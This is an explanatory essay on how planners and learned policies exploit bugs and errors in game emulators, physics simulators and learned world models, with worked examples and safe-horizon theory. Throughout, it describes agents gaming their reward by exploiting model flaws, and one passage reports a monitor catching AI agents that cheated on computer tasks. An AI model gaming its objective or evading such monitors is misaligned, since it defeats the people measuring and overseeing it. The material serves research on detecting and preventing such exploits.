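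### Planning in an exact copy of the game

Some planners don't need a learned model because they can search by running the game's own code. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games this way. The paper appeared at a joke conference on April 1, but the program is real. It uses an emulator, software that reproduces the console's hardware. The same button presses from the same saved state always produce the same result, so the program can save the game, try many sequences of button presses, then return to the saved state and play the sequence it scores highest.

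Murphy played each game for a short time and had his program look for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as he made progress, such as the level number or Mario's position. The program then searched for button presses that made those numbers go up, so Murphy didn't have to program a separate goal for each game.

Murphy's first attempt tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons, looked one frame ahead and chose the best. Mario at most twitched in place, because a button press rarely affects progress by the next frame, a sixtieth of a second later, and jumping over a pipe requires holding the button for 40 to 50 frames. Murphy then cut his own recorded play into ten-frame pieces and had the program build sequences from those.

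The final version kept 40 possible futures, each between 50 and 800 frames long. In every round, it took about 40 candidates for the next ten frames and tested each with all 40 futures. It then played the best candidate and replaced the least promising futures. The program occasionally varied a future by swapping opposite buttons, such as left and right. Otherwise, it mostly used actions that a human player had taken, but combined them in new orders.

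The program used at least one real bug in Super Mario Bros. In one scene, Mario bounces off an enemy called a Goomba and rises toward the feet of another. Touching an enemy from below should hurt him, but the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. Mario starts to fall just before the second Goomba hits him, so he "stomps" on it from below. The extra bounce carries him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. The exploit uses ordinary running and jumping and depends on their timing.

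Another bug held the program back through repetition. In the second level, Mario would climb onto a ledge to collect coins and get stuck in a dead end. As he jumped against the wall, a glitch scrolled the screen slightly without moving him forward. The program treated these small scrolls, along with counters that constantly rise, as progress, which helped keep him there until time ran out.

The program also used the pause button, which was in Murphy's recordings because players need it to start some games. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when the situation looked bad, until its random search found a good future. It then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, it paused just before losing and never resumed. The pause button worked as designed in both games, so these are not simulator bugs. Murphy suspects that pausing looked like modest progress because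 some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

Murphy's planner tested its plans in the same code that later carried them out, so its model had no errors to exploit but reproduced the game's bugs exactly. This accuracy made the Goomba bounce dependable. A learned model trained only on examples in which Mario was hurt when he touched Goombas from below would probably have predicted his death, and a planner using it would have avoided the jump.

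Nathan Lambert, one of the half-cheetah researchers, argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that software acting in a digital environment lacks a protection that robots have. The difference between simulation and reality blocks some of the most exploitative behavior in robots, but software can be used in the same environment where it learns.

### A bug behind ten ordinary actions

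A toy example shows why checking actions one at a time can fail completely. Suppose a game has four actions: left, right, jump and duck. In normal play, each makes up a quarter of all actions, and each choice is independent of the ones before it. Because of a bug, the game awards a million points to anyone who enters this exact sequence:

right, jump, left, left, duck, right, duck, jump, left, right

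A check on single actions finds nothing, because each action in the ten-action sequence occurs one time in four in normal play. Counting the actions doesn't help either, because three lefts, three rights, two jumps and two ducks are as even a mix as ten actions allow. Only one of the 25,200 ways to order those actions triggers the bug. A check on neighboring pairs also fails, because each of the 16 possible pairs is equally common.

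The probability that ten random actions match the whole sequence is:

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

That is about one in a million. A player pressing random buttons for 25,000 steps, the length of a full Q\*bert episode, would have about a 2.4 percent chance of triggering the bug, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

Checking the probability of whole sequences would not catch the exploit. Its ten actions together have a one-in-a-million probability, but so does every other sequence of ten actions, including those of normal players. A check that flags sequences this rare would flag all play, and one that flags only rarer sequences would flag none.

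Rarity becomes evidence only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose a checker knows the trigger and sees a player enter it. An exploiting player would do this almost every time and a normal player about once in a million tries, so the observation favors exploitation by about a million to one:

P(sequence | exploiting, trigger known) / P(sequence | normal) ≈ 1 / 4⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

Now suppose the checker knows only that some sequence triggers a bug, and that all of them are equally likely to be the one. The probability that an exploiting player enters the sequence the checker has just seen is then also 4⁻¹⁰:

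P(sequence | exploiting, trigger unknown) / P(sequence | normal) = 4⁻¹⁰ / 4⁻¹⁰ = 1

The checker has learned nothing from the ten actions. It needs some other information.

### What a check on whole trajectories needs to know

Unlike in the toy game, real players don't choose their moves independently, so a checker could learn which orders are common and flag the unusual ones. But a search can also find unusual behavior that breaks no rules. Murphy's program played Pac-Man by reversing direction mid-corridor and slipping through tiny gaps between ghosts. Few people would play like that, but Murphy mentions no bug involved. A checker based only on normal play could not distinguish this from an exploit.

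Looking for repeated sequences has a similar weakness. It could catch a player who enters the same ten actions again and again in the toy game, but it could also flag a running robot's normal stride and miss an exploit whose setup may need to happen only once.

Exploits like these can be easier to detect if a checker has access to states as well as actions. In the toy game, the code must somehow track how much of the sequence the player has entered. A checker that could read that part of memory and had the intended rules wouldn't need to evaluate the whole sequence. It could detect that the tenth action added a million points that no rule awarded. Q\*bert might be similar, since a checker could compare the points the game awards with the cubes and enemies that should have earned them. Both checks require a separate, correct account of the rules, which researchers often don't have.

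Repeated small errors are harder to catch by checking individual steps, because each one may be within the error that a researcher expects from a simulator. Suppose a check accepts any step whose energy is within 1 percent of the correct value. An exploit that gains 0.5 percent per step would pass every time, but after 500 steps the body would have about 12 times its starting energy. To catch this, the checker has to keep a running total of the energy the motors supply and compare it with the body's energy.

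A simpler option is to rule out certain states. *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a half-cheetah planner that discards any simulated sequence in which the torso tips too far or drops too low. The researchers did this to exclude falls, but the same rule should exclude cartwheels, whatever torques produce them. The rule works only because someone can say in advance which postures a running cheetah should never have, whereas nobody could have written such a rule for the blinking cubes before seeing them.

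People can sometimes recognize an exploit without a rule of this kind. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a researcher describes a student's evolutionary search in which the scores improved and then leveled off. The researcher knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot, which showed it using a physics bug to fly away.

Language models can also review whole trajectories, although the main evidence comes from a different setting. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a monitor on records of AI agents that cheated on computer tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts, the monitor detected 82 percent of the cheating when given the agents' reasoning, and 44 percent when given only their actions and the results. An evolved controller or a planner like PETS produces no written reasoning, so a monitor would have only the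 states, actions and rewards.

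## How optimization finds the errors of a learned model

A physics engine's bugs are in code that someone can read. A world model's errors are spread through the parameters of a neural network, and they tend to be largest where it had little or misleading data. Optimization finds them in the following way:

1. Researchers fit the model to transitions recorded during earlier behavior, such as random actions or human driving.
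2. A search compares new behaviors by their predicted return, which is the true return plus an error. A behavior with a large positive error can win even if its true return is poor.
3. The winning behavior often leads to states that are rare in the recordings. The model's errors are larger there, so more of the big false gains are there too. This is how optimization produces distribution shift.
4. Each predicted step still looks like an ordinary transition, and the usual test of a model, its one-step error on held-out recordings, stays small.

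Validation error is an average over recorded transitions, so it can be low even when a model predicts a few of them badly. If a model's error is 0.001 on 99.9 percent of recorded transitions and 1 on the rest, its validation error is about 0.002. A plan that stays in the badly predicted region has an error of 1 at every step, about 500 times the validation error.

When a program takes an action that its model overestimates, it records what really happened and can correct the model. It avoids actions that the model underestimates, so it may never collect the data that would correct those errors. A model that is fitted only once keeps both kinds of error.

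*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compares planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a network's input until the network gives a chosen wrong answer. In planning, the input is the action sequence and the wrong answer is a high return. The paper's first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The team trained a network on recordings of standard controllers running the reactor, then had an optimizer plan how to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kilopascals. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, which the standard controllers had probably rarely done. When the team ran the plan, the reactor behaved very differently from the model's predictions and exceeded the pressure limit.

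### A controller trained inside a model of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, using VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The player moves left or right to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A program solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

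Their system had three parts. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Its memory was a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updated at every step. The third part, a small controller with 1,088 parameters, chose each move from the 64 numbers and the hidden state.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted the first two networks to them. They then used an evolution strategy to train the controller to survive as long as possible. The controller never played the game during training, because the recurrent network supplied every new state.

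In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. The controller had only the game's normal moves, so the false gain must have come from how it combined them.

The hidden state helps explain how this was possible. In the real game, the game's code determines whether a monster fires, but in the model this depends on the hidden state, which changes with every move the controller makes. The controller could also read the hidden state, so evolution could favor movements that pushed the state toward values that produced no fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber compare reading the hidden state to having access to the game engine's memory. In the real game, the network still supplies its hidden state to the controller, but that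 state no longer affects the monsters.

To make such tricks harder, they added randomness to the model. The recurrent network's prediction is a mixture of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and the program draws the next state from this mixture. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. It changes each outcome's probability p to

p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all outcomes)

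and also adjusts how much each outcome varies. As a simplified example, suppose a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing at τ = 1. At τ = 1.15, the chance rises to about 13 percent. At τ = 0.5 it falls to 1.2 percent, and at τ = 0.1 it is about 3 in 10 billion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
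|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | Not reported | 210 ± 108 |

At temperature 0.10, the model never produces fireballs, whatever the controller does. Almost any controller would get a nearly perfect score, so this result needed no clever search, even though it looks like the most extreme exploit. The search also has no useful way to tell good controllers from bad ones, which would explain why the one it chose did about as well as random play in the real game. The difference of 17 steps between them could easily be chance.

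The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't say how often fireballs vanished. Testing a random policy inside the model at each temperature would help separate the two explanations. If the random policy also survived for about 2,000 steps, the high score would come from a fault that helps every controller.

At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller beat the best published score of 820. At 1.30, scores fell in both the model and the game because too much randomness made it hard to learn anything. Scores in the model were highest at 0.10, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

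### Gradient planners and adversarial action sequences

The evolution strategy and the cross-entropy method only compare total scores. A gradient planner also uses the model's internal calculations. It works out how the predicted outcome would change if each number in the plan changed slightly, then adjusts them all at once:

a ← a − η · ∇ₐ C(a)

Here a is the whole action sequence, C(a) is its predicted cost, such as the distance from a goal, and η is the size of the adjustment. Adjusting the sequence this way can be much faster than sampling thousands of sequences, but it relies on the slope of the model's predictions, while training normally checks only their values.

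A learned model can predict costs accurately but get their slopes badly wrong. Suppose the true cost has a slope of 1 with respect to a single action a, and the model adds a ripple of 0.01 · sin(1000a). The predicted cost is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope reaches 10. The slope of the predicted cost has the wrong sign at almost half of all points, and a gradient planner would usually get stuck in a nearby dip that doesn't exist in the real environment.

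Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this problem in DINO-WM. This is a latent world model, which means that it predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of the image itself. Its planner looks for actions whose predicted final description matches that of a goal image. The team defined a model-simulator gap:

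Δ = (distance from the goal in the simulator) − (distance from the goal in the model)

On 50 problems from PointMaze, a navigation task, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the actual one, so the gap between the two grew. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap on the same problems.

Boney and colleagues had found a similar contrast on the half-cheetah. With ensembles that PETS had trained for 300 episodes, the cross-entropy method earned an average return of 10,955. Adam, a standard gradient optimizer, chose actions that drove the simulated robot into unstable states, so there was no return to report. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither optimizer noticeably exploited the model. Boney and colleagues suggest that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors.

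If unfamiliar states were the whole problem, training the model on the planner's own trajectories should fix it. Agrawal and colleagues tried this. They ran the gradient planner's action sequences in the simulator, recorded the states that really followed and added them to the training data. They also tried altering the original training examples slightly, in whichever direction most increased the model's error, and training on those. The percentages below are success rates:

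| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After adding the planner's trajectories | After adding altered examples | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall (navigation) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze, and even there it did not shrink the gap between model and simulator. Training on the altered examples reduced the gap and made the predicted cost change more smoothly from one plan to the next. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient planning work. They tested only one way of adding data, on three tasks, but the results suggest that a model can have exploitable errors close to its training data.

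The model's gradients with respect to states can also be misleading. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts the intermediate states of a plan along with its actions. It blocks gradients through the model's state input, because the optimizer could otherwise exploit the model's erratic response to small changes in the state.

### Values from states that cannot occur

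Model errors can also mislead a program that doesn't plan whole sequences of actions. In a family of methods called Dyna, a program uses Q-learning on its real experience and makes extra updates from transitions predicted by a model. Each extra update relies on the estimated value of the predicted next state. If that state can't occur in reality, the program never gets real experience of it, and the state's estimated value is essentially arbitrary.

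Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call these hallucinated values in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They tested the idea in Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the middle and a border the agent can't enter. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. A network that has learned that "west" reduces the horizontal coordinate by one might well predict the same next to the border and place the agent inside it.

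Suppose γ is 0.9 and every value starts at 1. The model predicts that moving west from a square beside the border leads into the border, so planning shifts the value of that action toward 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the goal is ten moves away, the best real action is worth only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent prefers to push against the border. Real experience can lower the value of this action, but later planning updates can raise it again.

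For a controlled test, the team put this same error into an otherwise perfect model and started all values at 1. They compared five versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps, with 30 runs of each. Three versions updated the values of real states toward those of simulated states. Their rewards rose slightly, then leveled off, and after 100,000 steps their values beside the border were still falsely high. The other two versions earned far more reward. They used a model that runs backward, predicting which state came before a real one, and updated only toward the values of real states.

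This test shows that hallucinated values can mislead an agent under conditions the researchers set up. They also ran the methods on three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 transitions. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that updated the values of real states toward those of simulated states did worse than Q-learning without a model. In Cartpole, two of the three did better than Q-learning. One of the backward versions also did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. Hallucinated values are therefore a plausible cause of the failures on these tasks, but not the only possible one.

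Aminmansour and colleagues found broadly similar failures when they kept updating the model during learning, although some versions improved. New data can eventually correct a false high value that attracts the agent, but not a false low value that keeps it away.

### Accurate models that mislead a planner

People usually train a world model to predict the next state and then use it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested how closely a model's accuracy is related to the reward it helps a planner earn. They collected 1,000 models for the cart-pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, all trained with PETS. They measured each model's accuracy by its likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the states that actually followed. They then averaged the reward a planner earned with the model over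 ten trials.

| Data used to measure accuracy | Correlation with reward, cart-pole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Trajectories collected by PETS | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.59, means that accuracy accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. Accuracy over the whole state space predicted reward particularly poorly, perhaps because it includes many states that a good plan never visits.

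The team then searched for an accurate but misleading model. They started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the expert level of about 180. They used an evolution strategy to change only the network's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, and make the reward as low as possible without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around one time step.

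This result shows that misleading models with good validation scores exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training often produces them. Lambert and colleagues compared accuracy with real reward, but detecting model exploitation also requires the predicted return for the same plan, because a planner can choose a bad plan even when the model doesn't predict a high return for it.

### Current latent world models

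Tian, Wen and Li (2026) made that comparison in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* for three publicly released latent world models, including DINO-WM. In their main tests, they planned 25 actions with the cross-entropy method, trying 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in the simulator from the starting position, without replanning.

In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. On 148 problems from this task, the planner's success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds of search and then fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. During the search, the planner had a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. In every case where the team could compare a working plan with the failed plan that replaced it, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. These reversals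 fit the formal definition of model exploitation.

The team traced the problem on Wall to a fault in the released training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and still had a normal validation error. As a result, it underestimated by half how far each action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

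To check this explanation, the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further. The share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 5 percent, and the final success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. In a smaller test, the same extra training on the uncorrected data raised success to only 42 percent. This is unusually direct evidence of what caused an exploit, and it shows that exploitable errors can come from faulty data as well as from too little data.

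Large actions explain only some of the failures. In Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3 percent of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data. Forcing every action into that range didn't help, and the planner still failed on 16 percent of the problems it had previously solved. Here the model mispredicted combinations of actions that were individually within the training range.

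The predicted states did little to identify failed plans either. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be in all but one of the failed plans on Wall and in 95 percent of those on Cube. Tian and colleagues tested whether predicted cost could distinguish failed plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The best of several measures of how unusual the predicted states were scored only 0.63.

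Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and six lost 8 percent or less. The cross-entropy method with DINO-WM on PointMaze lost none. Agrawal and colleagues had also measured almost no gap for this combination, so their result was correct for PointMaze but does not carry over to Wall.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. The standard test on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. In this test, the same planner succeeded on 88 percent of the problems after its second plan.

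### Video models and false success

Some world models predict video, which makes their predictions easier for people to check but can also make errors look convincing. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes smooth changes between neighboring frames from consistency in the world the video depicts. A fireball that fades over several frames could pass a smoothness test although the game's rules don't allow it. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), similarly warns that a plausible video doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of a robot's actions.

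Researchers have begun to measure how often video models show robots succeeding when they would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four robot policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The true results came from a simulator. For the baseline model, the relationship was approximately:

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

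A policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7 percent of the time, and one that truly succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed about 82 percent of the time. The model overestimated the success of bad policies most, typically by showing a failed grasp as a completed task. The model that *DreamTrue* introduced had an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

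*PlayWorld* (2026) compared the success rates its world model predicted for robot policies with the rates measured on real robots. The correlation was 0.88, while other world models showed large discrepancies. The measured rates are uncertain because each policy had only 20 real trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

Both comparisons show that the models produce false successes even without a search for them. The comparisons do not directly measure exploitation, because the researchers used the models to evaluate policies, not to train them. A policy trained in such a model would earn reward for each false success, a problem that both *WoVR* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) try to reduce.

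### A shortcut in a driving simulator

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. They trained steering policies in two simulators built from recordings of human driving. One was a learned video model. The other, which they call reprojective, estimated the distance to everything in a recorded image and redrew the scene as it would look from a slightly different position.

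The policy exploited the reprojective simulator, not the learned world model. Redrawing an image leaves visible flaws, such as smears and wrong lighting, which get worse as the simulated car moves further from the recorded position. Because the simulator's training signal taught the policy to steer back toward good human driving, these flaws contained information about the correct action. The policy learned to predict its next action from them, even though real camera images don't contain them.

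To discourage this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information the policy's vision network could pass to the part that chose the steering. They added random noise to the network's output, which limits each number to ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal to noise. At S = 1, the limit is half a bit, so 1,400 numbers could carry at most 700 bits, roughly the total the team allowed. This leaves less room for details such as smears, but the team doesn't compare policies trained with and without the limit.

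They did compare training in the two simulators with simple imitation of recorded driving. The driving tests took place in a separate simulator, MetaDrive:

| Training method | Lane-centering tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Average error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

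The policy with the lowest error on recorded drives was by far the worst at driving. In a recording, the car's next position never depends on the policy's choice, so a small steering error doesn't change what the policy sees next, whereas in a driving test it does. Testing on recordings has the same weakness as one-step validation of world models.

The learned world model was also inaccurate. When the team commanded a sideways movement of half a meter, the generated video showed a smaller one. Goff and colleagues don't report that the policy exploited this error, and the policies from both simulators worked well enough to use on real roads. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the policy from the reprojective simulator, which steered for 48 percent of the distance, and 40,026 trips with the policy from the world model, which steered for 52 percent. Drivers were willing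 to use both policies, but the team doesn't report how often either one made steering mistakes learned from a simulator's flaws.

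## What a longer planning horizon adds

A planner that looks further ahead has more action sequences to choose from. It also relies more on predictions that the model makes from its own earlier predictions, and these tend to be less accurate. Both effects can add exploits, although a longer horizon can also remove some.

### More sequences and more distant rewards

With |A| possible actions at each step, there are |A|^H sequences of H actions, so each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by |A|. The half-cheetah's torques vary continuously, but even if each of its six joints had only two settings, there would be 2¹⁸⁰ (about 10⁵⁴) possible 30-step plans.

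The toy game with the ten-action bug shows how the horizon affects a single exploit. Suppose a planner tries every sequence as long as its horizon, presses the first button of the best one and plans again. With a horizon of 10, it finds the million points at once. With a horizon of 7, it finds them only when its last three presses happen to match the first three in the trigger. If it presses buttons at random until then, the odds are:

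| Planning horizon | Sequences to check before each press | Chance that a press brings the reward into view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | Already in view |
| 9 | 262,144 | 1 in 4 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 262,144 |

A shorter horizon delays this exploit but doesn't rule it out. With a horizon of 5, a planner pressing at random takes about 1,024 presses to enter the first half of the trigger. It checks 1,024 sequences before each press, so it checks about a million in total, the same as a single search with a horizon of 10. But a planner with other rewards to collect wouldn't press at random and might never enter the first half.

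A discount factor limits the horizon less strictly than a cutoff does. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and a player who earns 1 point per step has a discounted return of 10. But a false reward of a million points 100 steps away is still worth 1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 27. A planner that discounts could therefore give up all its real rewards to pursue the false one, while a planner with a cutoff at step 10 would ignore it.

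Exploits that work by repetition, such as the half-cheetah's cartwheels, need less foresight because they pay along the way.

Looking further ahead can also make an exploit less attractive. Suppose a model falsely predicts a gain of 5 at step 3 and correctly predicts a loss of 20 from a fall at step 15. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead takes the false gain, but one that looks 20 steps ahead avoids it.

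### How prediction errors compound

In a rollout, an early error affects every later prediction. Suppose the model mispredicts each next state by at most e, even when its input is correct. Suppose also that it turns a difference of d between two input states into a difference of at most L·d between its outputs. After H steps, the error is at most:

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

The table gives this limit as a multiple of e:

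| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 30 | 164 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | about 138,000 |

Prediction error levels off in a heavily damped system because small differences in state shrink over time, but it keeps growing for a pole balanced on its end, where small differences grow. Collisions are especially difficult, because a foot that just catches a ledge soon ends up in a very different place from one that just misses it.

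*WoVR* measured this growth in video world models of a simulated robot arm. It compared predicted and true video using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means no difference. For its own model, LPIPS rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. For Cosmos-Predict2, an existing model, it rose from 0.164 to 0.315. Both scores roughly doubled when the video became four times as long. But LPIPS doesn't measure whether the robot completed its task, and a small image difference could hide a missed grasp.

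These tests used recorded actions. Training a policy inside the model also brings distribution shift, which can increase the one-step error e.

### Why almost any wrong model ranks some policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. The paper proves that this happens whenever the set of policies contains at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's in each state. The only exceptions are when the model or the environment gives every policy the same return, and when the model ranks all the policies correctly.

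The proof looks at how the true return and the predicted return change as the action probabilities change. Suppose there are two adjustable probabilities, x and y. The true return rises by 1 for each unit of x and doesn't depend on y. The predicted return also rises by 1 for each unit of x, but it wrongly rises by 0.1 for each unit of y. Now increase x by 0.05 units for every unit by which y decreases:

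change in true return = 0.05

change in predicted return = 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05

A small step in this direction improves the policy but makes it look worse in the model. The same reasoning applies wherever the true return and the model's return rise fastest in even slightly different directions. The paper proves that if they rise fastest in the same direction everywhere, the model must rank all the policies correctly.

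The theorem still holds if we restrict the search to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best possible return, or to policies that are almost deterministic.

In the example, however, an optimizer that followed the steepest rise in predicted return would move mostly along x, and the true return would rise too. The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that a search will end at the worse policy. With finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. If its true return exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by more than twice the model's largest error in predicted return, the model also ranks it first, even if there are reversals among other policies.

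The richness condition also excludes many practical searches. A small neural network can't adjust its action probabilities independently in each of a game's millions of states, and a planner that compares whole sequences of discrete actions has a finite set of candidates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no general guarantee for finite sets, but exploitation is sometimes impossible for them. In one of its examples, the program earns 1 point whenever its action matches the current state. One policy always matches, one never does, and the third always takes the same action. However the states change, the first always earns the most and the second earns nothing, so every possible model ranks the three correctly.

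### The safe horizon

Most users can tolerate a model that misranks two nearly equal policies, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a weaker condition with a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the real environment but more than ε lower in the model. The paper then works out how long the effective horizon can be before such a pair of policies becomes possible.

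The calculation starts from the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's return can differ between two models of the same task. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst one-step error, the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any event at the next step, over all states and actions. If δ is 0.01, the random outcomes of the real environment and the model can be paired so that, from the same state and action, both move to the same next state with probability at least 0.99.

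After t steps, the two runs are still together with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. While they are together they earn the same rewards, and once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The gap between a policy's true and predicted returns is therefore at most:

Σₜ γᵗ · [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Writing H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) turns this into:

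gap ≤ δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

Kearns and Singh published the original simulation lemma in 2002, and Lobel and Parr proved this tighter form in 2024. At first, the limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Later it approaches H, the largest return that any policy could earn. With a one-step error of 0.01:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible gap | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
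| 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

For a model to be ε-exploitable, its errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If the limit on the gap is no greater than ε, this can't happen. Setting the limit equal to ε gives a quadratic equation:

H² − (1 + ε)H + ε − ε/δ = 0

Its positive solution is the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

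At a tolerance of ε = 1, which equals the largest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon | Matching discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Planning about ten times as far requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate, partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the maximum return grows. A tolerance of 1 is about 9 percent of the maximum return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 percent at 101. If the tolerance is always 10 percent of the maximum return, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows roughly in proportion to the model's accuracy. It is about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001.

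The paper also gives an example that reaches the limit exactly. The program starts in a state that gives 1 point per step. One button is safe, and the other has a chance δ of moving the program to a state that gives no points and has no exit. The model swaps the two buttons. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, always pressing the safe button earns 100 points and always pressing the risky one earns about 50. A planner that uses the model presses the risky button and loses about half its return, although the model's predictions are off by only one percentage point at each step.

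### What the safe horizon leaves out

The limit covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, and typical errors may do much less damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the limit with actual gaps in a three-state problem at γ = 0.9. In two cases where the models disagreed about the ranking, the actual gaps were 0.66 and 4.35, against limits of 8.79 and 8.52. In a third case, the limit was 5.58, but both models ranked the tested policies in the same order. A horizon longer than the safe one therefore isn't necessarily dangerous.

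Finding δ for a real model is also difficult. Unlike validation error, δ is the worst case over all states and actions, including ones nobody has recorded. A single place where the physics engine lets a body pass through a wall could raise δ to 1, which would reduce the safe horizon to 1 + ε.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and its measure of error works poorly for continuous physics. If a joint moves to an angle of 0.5 and the model predicts 0.500001, the two values differ, so δ is 1, the same as for a prediction that is far off. For deterministic physics, the earlier formula with e and L is more informative because it accounts for the size of the error.

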